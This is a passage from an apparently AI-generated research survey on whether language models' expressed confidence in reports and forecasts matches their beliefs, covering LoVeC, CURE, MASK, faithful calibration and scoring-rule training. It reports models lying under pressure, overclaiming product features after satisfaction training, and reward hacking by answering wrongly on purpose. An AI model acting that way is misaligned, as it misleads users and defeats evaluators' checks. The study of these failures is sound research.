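Another approach is to train the model to express its confidence as it writes. Band and colleagues (2024) did this with linguistic calibration, which uses reinforcement learning to put phrases such as "I believe", or a percentage, into the text. Ordinary prose expresses confidence in a similar way. But Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) left this method out of their comparison in *LOVEC* because such phrases are hard to score automatically.

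LoVeC trains a model to add a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence, and was tested with two training methods. With GRPO, the model writes several answers with scores, a fact-checking model grades each sentence against evidence, and the reward is higher when the scores match the grades. With DPO, the model learns to prefer an answer scored with the fact-checker's grades over the same answer with random scores.

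The first kind uses a logarithmic reward, which penalizes extreme overconfidence more heavily than the Brier score does. If a sentence is false, raising the stated confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the Brier penalty from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the logarithmic penalty from 2.3 to 4.6.

The next table shows results for Llama 3 8B when every method rated a fixed text. The first dataset, WildHallucinations, covers subjects that people have asked chatbots about. LUQ measures how much other answers support each sentence. The correlation is between the ranking of sentences by confidence and their ranking by accuracy.

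| Method | Chatbot subjects: Brier | ECE | Correlation | Biographies: Brier | ECE | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 0.108 | 0.060 | 0.09 | 0.209 | 0.241 | 0.01 |
| LUQ | 0.145 | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.200 | 0.295 | 0.64 |
| LoVeC (GRPO) | 0.057 | 0.025 | 0.57 | 0.085 | 0.042 | 0.65 |
| LoVeC (DPO) | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.60 | 0.090 | 0.073 | 0.66 |

The first row shows the trap that Liu and Wang describe. On the chatbot subjects, prompting alone beat LUQ on both the Brier score and ECE, although its confidence scores barely distinguished accurate sentences from inaccurate ones. LoVeC greatly improved calibration but ranked the sentences only slightly better than LUQ. In a test with another model, Gemma 2 9B, LoVeC was also about 20 times faster than LUQ because it doesn't need extra answers. Combining the two methods raised the correlation by about five points, so each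 provides some information that the other doesn't.

Training requires access to the model's weights and a large supply of sentences that a fact-checker can grade. Zhang and colleagues tested only two small models, both now old. A LoVeC report also has a number after every sentence, which would look odd to most readers.

Liu and Wang's method, CURE, moves the confidence estimates into the model's reasoning. The model thinks about the question, lists the claims it could make and gives each a probability. It then drops the claims below a chosen threshold and writes the answer from the rest, printing the probability beside each one. Training has three stages:

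1. The model learns to produce relevant, checkable claims in the right format.
2. It learns to prefer lists with corrected probabilities over lists with the same claims and its original probabilities.
3. It receives rewards for correct claims. These rewards don't apply to the words and numbers that express confidence, so this stage shouldn't undo the previous one.

Training for accuracy and calibration together worked less well. About 95% of the resulting model's probabilities exceeded 0.9, whether or not the claims were correct.

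With Llama 3.1 8B, the full method raised accuracy on a set of varied questions called FactBench to 84.4%, compared with 77.1% for a rival method trained only for factuality. AUROC rose from 0.541 for the original model, with confidence taken from its token probabilities, to 0.667. On biographies, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but all three measures of confidence got worse:

| Biographies | Original model | CURE |
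|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.124 | 0.189 |
| Brier score | 0.239 | 0.268 |
| AUROC | 0.691 | 0.676 |

Liu and Wang attribute the original model's better calibration to its frequent errors and uniformly low confidence. This explanation is incomplete, because uniform confidence would produce an AUROC near 0.5.

CURE's probabilities also appear less accurate than a constant prediction. Their Brier score on FactBench was 0.195. If the accuracy figure of 0.844 covers the same claims, assigning that probability to every claim would have scored about 0.132.

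The reward in the third stage adds 1 point for each correct claim and subtracts 0.6 for every claim, correct or not. Adding a claim therefore raises the expected reward only if the claim has more than a 60% chance of being right. As a side effect, a model trained this way on predictions would learn to leave out events it gave a roughly 50% chance, which are often the ones a reader most wants to hear about.

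### The missing evidence on forecasts

No published study seems to take unrequested forecasts from ordinary model-written reports, give each a probability and score them against outcomes. Some studies do part of this. In Soru and Marshall's study, a model wrote the forecasts, but a separate step produced the probabilities. Pham and Cunningham's stories contained no probabilities. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes agents that write a full forecasting report, but the Brier score covers only the one probability requested for each question.

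The closest study is *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026). It compared forecasts with actual outcomes in investment reports on 25 large US companies, written by research agents from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Perplexity. It also checked whether the reports' claims matched their cited sources, making it a rare comparison of factual and forecasting performance in the same kind of text.

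The table shows results for reports modelled on those of one investment firm. The error in financial forecasts is the gap between forecast and result, as a percentage of the average of the two. The error in target prices is a percentage of the actual share price.

| Author | Claims that matched their sources | Error in financial forecasts | Error in six-month target prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 86.0% | 21.5% | 27.4% |
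| Perplexity | 75.6% | 27.6% | 19.1% |
| Gemini | 69.6% | 23.1% | 28.0% |
| Grok | 53.2% | 17.5% | 49.3% |
| The firm's analysts | – | 17.1% | 30.2% |

Of the four agents, Grok had the worst record on sources but the smallest error in financial forecasts and by far the largest error in target prices. Four agents are too few to establish a pattern, but the table doesn't support the idea that an author with reliable facts will also make reliable forecasts.

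The study can't show whether confidence tracked accuracy, because the forecasts had no probabilities. The forecasts also weren't incidental, because the agents were prompted to write a standard investment report, which includes forecasts. The agents wrote the reports retrospectively, in some cases after the companies had published their results. They were told to use only earlier information, and Haque and colleagues found that nearly all the citations complied. As with the date filters discussed earlier, that doesn't rule out a leak, because an agent can use later information without citing it.

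### What changes when nobody knows the outcome

Results on factual questions may not carry over to predictions, even for the same model. Agreement between repeated answers works as a measure of confidence in facts partly because a model that hasn't learned somebody's date of birth will often give a different date each time. An election, however, has only a few plausible results. Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to the Norland government's defeat and always writes the more likely outcome. If it writes ten reports, the government will lose in all ten. The same would happen if the model assigned defeat a 95% probability, so agreement between the reports can't distinguish the two cases.

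A good AUROC is also lower for forecasts than for factual claims. Somebody with the right reference book could score 1 on facts, but even an ideal forecaster can't know how every uncertain event will turn out. Suppose half of the events in a report have a true probability of 0.7 and the other half 0.3, and the forecaster states exactly these probabilities. A randomly chosen event that happens will have a higher stated probability than one that doesn't 49% of the time, and the two will tie 42% of the time. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. No forecaster could do better on these events, though the same score on facts would leave plenty of room for improvement. Selective reporting can lower the score further.

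Training is also harder, because LoVeC and CURE need a verdict on each claim during training, and a prediction for 2028 can't be checked in time. Developers could train on past events instead, as Chandak and colleagues did with short answers, but they would have to keep later information out of the reports.

Most of these studies measure confidence through token probabilities, repeated answers or a number that the model had to provide. Readers of an ordinary report see none of these. A model could rank its claims well by any of these measures and still write every sentence in the same assured tone, so the reader would not benefit from the ranking.

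One set of new reports could test how far the evidence on factual claims applies to forecasts, because each report contains both. After writing a report, a model can rate its confidence in every claim without changing the text, as in LoVeC's test on fixed answers. Coders can calculate one AUROC for the factual commitments immediately and another for the predictions once their deadlines have passed. If the models that rank their facts well also rank their forecasts well, a factual test could give an early indication of how far to trust a model's confidence in its predictions.

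## Judging honesty from the scores

The scores for a report can bear on three different questions: whether the predictions came true, whether the confidence in the text matched how often events happened, and whether the text expressed the probabilities that the model itself held. Suppose three models each write 100 predictions about Norland:

| Model's own probability for each | Probability in the text | Events that happen | Right? | Calibrated? | Honest? |
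|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 60 | Wrong 40 times | Yes | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 100 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 100 | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the last column concerns honesty, and outcomes can't show whether a model was honest. A model whose own probability really was 1.0 would have written the same text as the third model and had the same results. Testing honesty therefore requires evidence of the model's own probability.

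### Honesty and accuracy in MASK

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty separately from accuracy. It defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model believes and is meant to convince somebody. Accuracy is whether the belief matches the truth. Each of the 1,500 examples gives a model a reason to state something false. The researchers then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. They treat consistent answers as the model's belief.

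Among ten leading models of the time, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy but −0.60 with honesty, so an accurate report is weak evidence that the model that wrote it is honest.

Later results also suggest that honesty depends on more than size. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports a MASK honesty score of 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b and about 45% for the coding model it assesses, which was similar to the other models in the comparison. Scores fell when the judge saw only the final response without the reasoning, as most readers of a report do. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), adjusting the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B as it wrote raised its score from 53.6% to 81.2%, although the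 gains were smaller on examples about statistics.

Some responses scored as lies on MASK may not be lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss an example in which the model plays a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its ramrod posture, which looks more like fiction than an attempt to fool anyone. Most of the models they asked also rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than prompts from real users.

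Ren and colleagues report that GPT-4o's own account of whether it had lied matched their verdict 83.6% of the time. But an actor would also admit afterwards that a line was untrue, so this doesn't rule out role-play.

MASK also requires a definite statement to compare with a definite belief, but honesty about forecasts is a matter of degree. A report that calls the Norland government's defeat "very likely", when the model would put it at 55%, overstates the model's confidence without being flatly false.

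### Faithful calibration

Faithful calibration measures that degree. It compares the decisiveness of each statement, meaning how confident it sounds, with the model's intrinsic confidence, an estimate of its own confidence based on its behaviour. *MetaFaith* (2025) gives the formula for a text with N statements:

faithful calibration = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |dₙ − cₙ|

Here dₙ is the decisiveness of statement n and cₙ is the model's confidence in it. Suppose three statements have decisiveness 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the model's confidence in them is 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5. The gaps are 0.3, 0 and 0.2, which average 0.17, so the score is 1 − 0.17 = 0.83.

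The score would be the same if the text had understated the model's confidence by the same amounts. Coders should therefore also report the average signed gap, here +0.17, because overstatement and understatement mislead readers in opposite ways.

An average can also hide one badly misleading statement among many good ones. If a model's confidence is 0.95 in nine statements and 0.30 in the tenth, but it expresses 0.95 confidence in all ten, the score is 0.935. Averaging within each confidence level first, and then across the levels, gives 0.675. The second method is better for testing whether a model expresses doubt when its confidence is low.

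### Do uncertainty words track a model's confidence?

Decisiveness usually means how confident a text sounds to people. A model could use "perhaps" differently from people but still consistently, and a reader could then learn what the model means by it. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, using 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets.

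For each answer, they sampled more answers to the same question. A model's confidence in a sentence was the share of those answers that didn't contradict it. For each model and dataset, they then gave each expression a value by averaging the model's confidence in all the sentences containing it.

These values predicted the model's confidence in new sentences from the same dataset fairly well, with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16. On a different dataset, the error was 0.12 to 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a reader who had learned how much confidence "perhaps" indicates in GPT-5's answers on one subject could badly misjudge it on another.

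The values were also close together within each dataset, with a standard deviation typically between 8% and 29% of the mean, depending on the model.

Eleven of the 13 models ranked the expressions in a similar order from one dataset to the next, with rank correlations of at least 0.68. Much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged ones, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it hardly changed for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. For many models, whether a sentence is hedged may therefore be more informative than which hedge it uses.

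The models in this study gave short answers to questions, with at most one such expression per sentence. A long report can express doubt in more ways, so the results may not carry over exactly.

### Is intrinsic confidence the same as belief?

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, find it plausible but unproven that models have degrees of belief. They also argue that even if models do have them, the usual ways of measuring them (asking for a number, sampling repeated answers and reading output probabilities) may not reveal them.

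Repeated sampling assumes that the share of samples giving an answer equals the model's degree of belief in it. Researchers seldom state this assumption, but Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) do in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. They tested one consequence with two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. The whole question can't be easier than its second step, in which the director's name is given. Yet on 31% of the questions, the samples from a Qwen model implied more confidence in the whole than in the second step. The experiment can't show whether the model's beliefs are incoherent or the samples don't reveal them.

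Asking the same model to state probabilities did no better. Its probabilities for competing answers should have added up to 1, but the total was off by about 5 on average because the model was nearly certain of each answer in turn.

The choice of method can even change which model seems more honest. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, applied three estimates of confidence to the same written reasoning:

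| Source of confidence | DeepSeek-R1-8B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states and token probabilities | 0.771 | 0.734 |
| Token probabilities alone | 0.784 | 0.759 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.660 | 0.674 |

The figures are versions of faithful calibration averaged over confidence levels. DeepSeek's model is ahead on the first two and behind on the third. The token measure has no natural upper limit, so Gani and colleagues divided it by 8 and capped it at 1. A different divisor would have given the same text different scores.

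The study also shows why a cautious tone is poor evidence of honesty. Training Llama 3.1 8B on long reasoning examples made its answers to graduate-level questions sound less certain, lowering their decisiveness from 0.80 to 0.46. Its confidence, as estimated from hidden states, rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) are more optimistic in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. They treat faithful uncertainty as a form of honesty, and point out that it only requires a model to report its own state, which should be easier than knowing the truth. If a model states something false with confidence, and is in fact confident about it, they call the error an "honest mistake". By "confident" they mean roughly that the model would give the same answer if asked again.

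That definition works for facts but not for forecasts. A model that gives the government a 70% chance of defeat may predict defeat in every report it writes. If a report honestly calls defeat "likely", it will then look underconfident compared with the repeated samples, which all predict defeat.

### Comparing the report with a direct question

No single measure of belief is good enough, so a practical test should use several and look at where they disagree:

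1. Have the model write a report, and have readers infer a probability for each prediction.
2. In new conversations that don't include the report, ask the model directly for the probability of each event. Give it the same date and source material. Vary the wording, and sometimes ask for the probability that the event won't happen. If the two answers don't add up to about 1, the model has no stable answer to compare with the prose.
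3. Generate perhaps 20 more reports from the original prompt. Count how many make the same prediction, how many make the opposite one and how many don't mention the event.
4. Once the outcomes are known, score both the inferred probabilities and the direct answers.

For three of the Norland predictions, the results might look like this:

| Prediction | Inferred from prose | Direct answer | Same / opposite / not mentioned |
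|---|---|---|---|
| A: battery opens in spring | 0.90 | 0.60 | 17 / 0 / 3 |
| D: government loses its majority | 0.70 | 0.70 | 20 / 0 / 0 |
| E: government claims the credit | 0.75 | 0.75 | 4 / 0 / 16 |

Faithful calibration is 0.90 if the direct answers are used as the model's confidence, and A is the only prediction with a gap. The score is 0.70 if confidence is instead the share of reports that repeat the prediction. E then looks worst, although 16 reports merely left it out. Liu and Cohan's method, which is based on contradictions, would give 0.78 because no report contradicts any of the predictions.

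For forecasts, the direct answer is the best of these comparisons because it is a probability of the event. Repetition is more useful for showing which predictions are stable and which incidental. Even the direct answer is an imperfect record of belief, because Yamin and colleagues found that models' decisions can reflect information missing from their stated probabilities.

If events like A turn out to happen about 60% of the time, the model had a better forecast available than the one its report conveyed. That is a good reason to change the report, whether or not anyone would call it dishonest.

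### Innocent reasons for a gap

A gap between the prose and the direct answer can have causes other than dishonesty. Market reports conventionally state forecasts with a plain "will", and a user may have asked for a confident tone or a scenario. A 200-word limit leaves little room for qualifications. The model may also have reasoned at length before answering the direct question but not before writing each sentence. Readers may also infer more confidence from a word than the model used it to express.

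The prompt can also change the forecast itself. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to admit otherwise. They think the instruction changed what Gemini believed about itself. Similarly, a prompt describing a government in crisis may make a model expect the government to fall, so evaluators should ask the direct question both with and without that description.

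Most of these explanations are easy to test by changing one thing at a time. The model can write the report again with a higher word limit, or with a probability after each prediction. To test its vocabulary, a coder can give it a probability, have it write a sentence expressing that probability, and ask readers what probability they infer. If readers regularly infer 0.8 when the model was given 0.6, much of the gap for A comes from its wording.

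Dishonesty becomes a more plausible explanation if the gap depends on who will read the report. Suppose we give the model the same facts and tell it to be candid both times, but ask for one version for a company selling shares in the battery and another for the battery's insurer. If the model's direct answer is 0.60 both times but readers infer 0.90 from the first version and 0.60 from the second, genre and vocabulary are unlikely to explain the gap.

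### Vagueness, blanket hedging and selective truth

A model can mislead readers even when every probability it states matches its beliefs. MASK counts evasive answers separately, but its honesty score is the share of examples without a lie. Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore scores 73.4%, although no model gave an explicitly honest answer in more than 46% of cases. The rest of its score came from evasions and examples where it had no consistent belief.

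One form of evasion is wording that nobody can prove wrong, such as "relations will cool". *AVCORP* (2026), a classification of deceptive tactics, includes generic phrases that "commit to nothing" but treats them as defensive and careless about the truth. That seems fair for many reports, since a model may write vaguely because its training text was vague. A coder can learn more by asking the model what would prove the sentence wrong.

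Blanket hedging is harder to detect from the usual scores. As an earlier example showed, a text that uses one word for several degrees of confidence can still look calibrated, and its faithful calibration can also be fairly high. If a model puts half of its predictions at 0.9 and half at 0.5, and readers take "probably" to mean 0.7 throughout, faithful calibration is 0.80. But readers can't tell the strong predictions from the weak ones, even though the model's confidence in them differed. Yona and colleagues make the same objection to uniform hedging.

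The natural check is whether the prose moves with the direct answers. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, use a similar measure, which they call the Bullshit Index:

index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability a model gives a statement and whether it asserts or denies that statement. An index near 1 means that the model's claims have little to do with its beliefs. An index near 0 can mean sincerity if r is positive, or systematic lying if r is negative. For a report, a coder could correlate the inferred probabilities with the direct answers. If the report hedges every claim equally, the inferred probabilities are all the same and the correlation can't be calculated, so the coder should check their spread first.

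A report can mislead by omission even if every sentence is faithful. It might correctly give the battery's capacity, cost and popularity but omit the 40% chance the model would assign, if asked, to regulators closing it. Liang and colleagues call misleading with true statements "paltering", which MASK excludes by design. Faithful calibration does not capture it either, because the formula covers only the statements in the text.

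To detect selective reporting, coders can ask readers what they conclude from the whole report. If readers conclude that the battery has an 85% chance of operating through 2028, but the model says 55% when asked directly, the report has misled them. A short report has to leave things out, so the important comparison is between omissions that favour its conclusion and omissions that don't.

### What happens when scores become training targets

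Training can weaken the link between what a model's internal probabilities indicate and what it writes. Liang and colleagues studied shopping assistants that had private information about products. After training that rewarded user satisfaction, Llama 3 8B claimed that a product had the desired feature in 84.5% of cases where it had no information either way, up from 20.9%. The researchers conclude that the model had mainly become uncommitted to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

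Rewarding accurate probabilities is an obvious alternative. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 resolved yes/no questions, using a different strictly proper rule as the reward in each of five versions. They tested each version on 965 other questions. Four of the results were:

| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
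|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Beta(8,8), which emphasises forecasts near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

In theory, each of these rules rewards stating the true probability, but the models trained with them differed, especially in calibration. The main comparison used only one training run per rule, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

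These rewards depended only on the final number and the outcome. Such training could greatly improve a model's direct answers without changing how it words its reports, and the gap between the two might even grow.

A proper scoring rule can also backfire if the model chooses what to predict. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, consider a model that answers a question and states its confidence that the answer is right. Under a plain Brier reward, an honest attempt with a 70% chance of success has an expected penalty of 0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 has no penalty. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and show that it can happen in training on real datasets.

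Their remedy is to reward correct answers as well. If a correct answer earns one point and the Brier penalty has weight k, a model that answers with probability p of being right, and reports p honestly, expects

p − k × p(1 − p)

With k = 1, the score is p², so a better answer always scores higher. With k = 2 and p = 0.3, the score is −0.12, and the model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose. The scheme avoids this incentive only if k is at most 1.

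A model writing a report has even more freedom, because it also chooses which questions to answer. Rewarding its average Brier score would favour predictions of near certainties, much as CURE's reward favours dropping doubtful claims. Adding a point for every correct prediction would encourage padding. Training on a fixed list of questions for each report avoids both problems.

Faithful calibration has a different weakness as a training target, because a model can match the confidence it expresses to its measured confidence by changing either one. If repeated answers define its confidence, a model that writes the same assured report every time gets a perfect score. If direct answers define it, the model can learn to exaggerate those too, though scoring them against outcomes would discourage this. Yona and colleagues also warn that a model may learn only the style of doubt, for example by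 hedging whenever a question mentions something rare. Developers should therefore keep at least one measure of confidence out of training and use it only for testing.

### Should vague predictions carry a penalty?

The argument for a penalty is that authors can otherwise improve their scores by being vague. In the earlier example, leaving out three undecidable predictions more than halved an author's Brier score. An author can express uncertainty without being vague. For example, "a 50% chance of a recalled ambassador by June" expresses plenty of doubt and is easy to check.

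A fixed penalty of 0.25 for each undecidable prediction also gives a calibrated author no reason to be vague, because that author's clear forecasts have an expected score of at most 0.25. Only badly miscalibrated authors would gain from vagueness. For example, if an author's 90% forecasts come true 60% of the time, they score 0.33 on average.

Sometimes the evidence supports only a rough prediction. A model pushed to be precise may invent a date or a threshold, and readers will trust that baseless detail. People also disagree about which statements are evasive. When Liang and colleagues asked people to label weasel words, paltering and similar tactics, agreement was hardly better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.03 and 0.18). Their model judge agreed with the majority 70% to 90% of the time, but a penalty based on such a judge would partly train models to match how that judge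 happens to label statements.

The penalty is easier to justify in an evaluation, where it corrects an unfair comparison, than in training, where it changes how the model writes. If developers do use it in training, they should apply it only when the model could have made a more specific forecast. To check this for "relations will cool", they can ask the model several times what event would prove the sentence wrong by the end of 2027, and how probable that event is. If the model keeps naming the same event with a similar probability, it left a usable forecast out of the report. If the event changes every time, the vague sentence may have been the most honest one the model could write.
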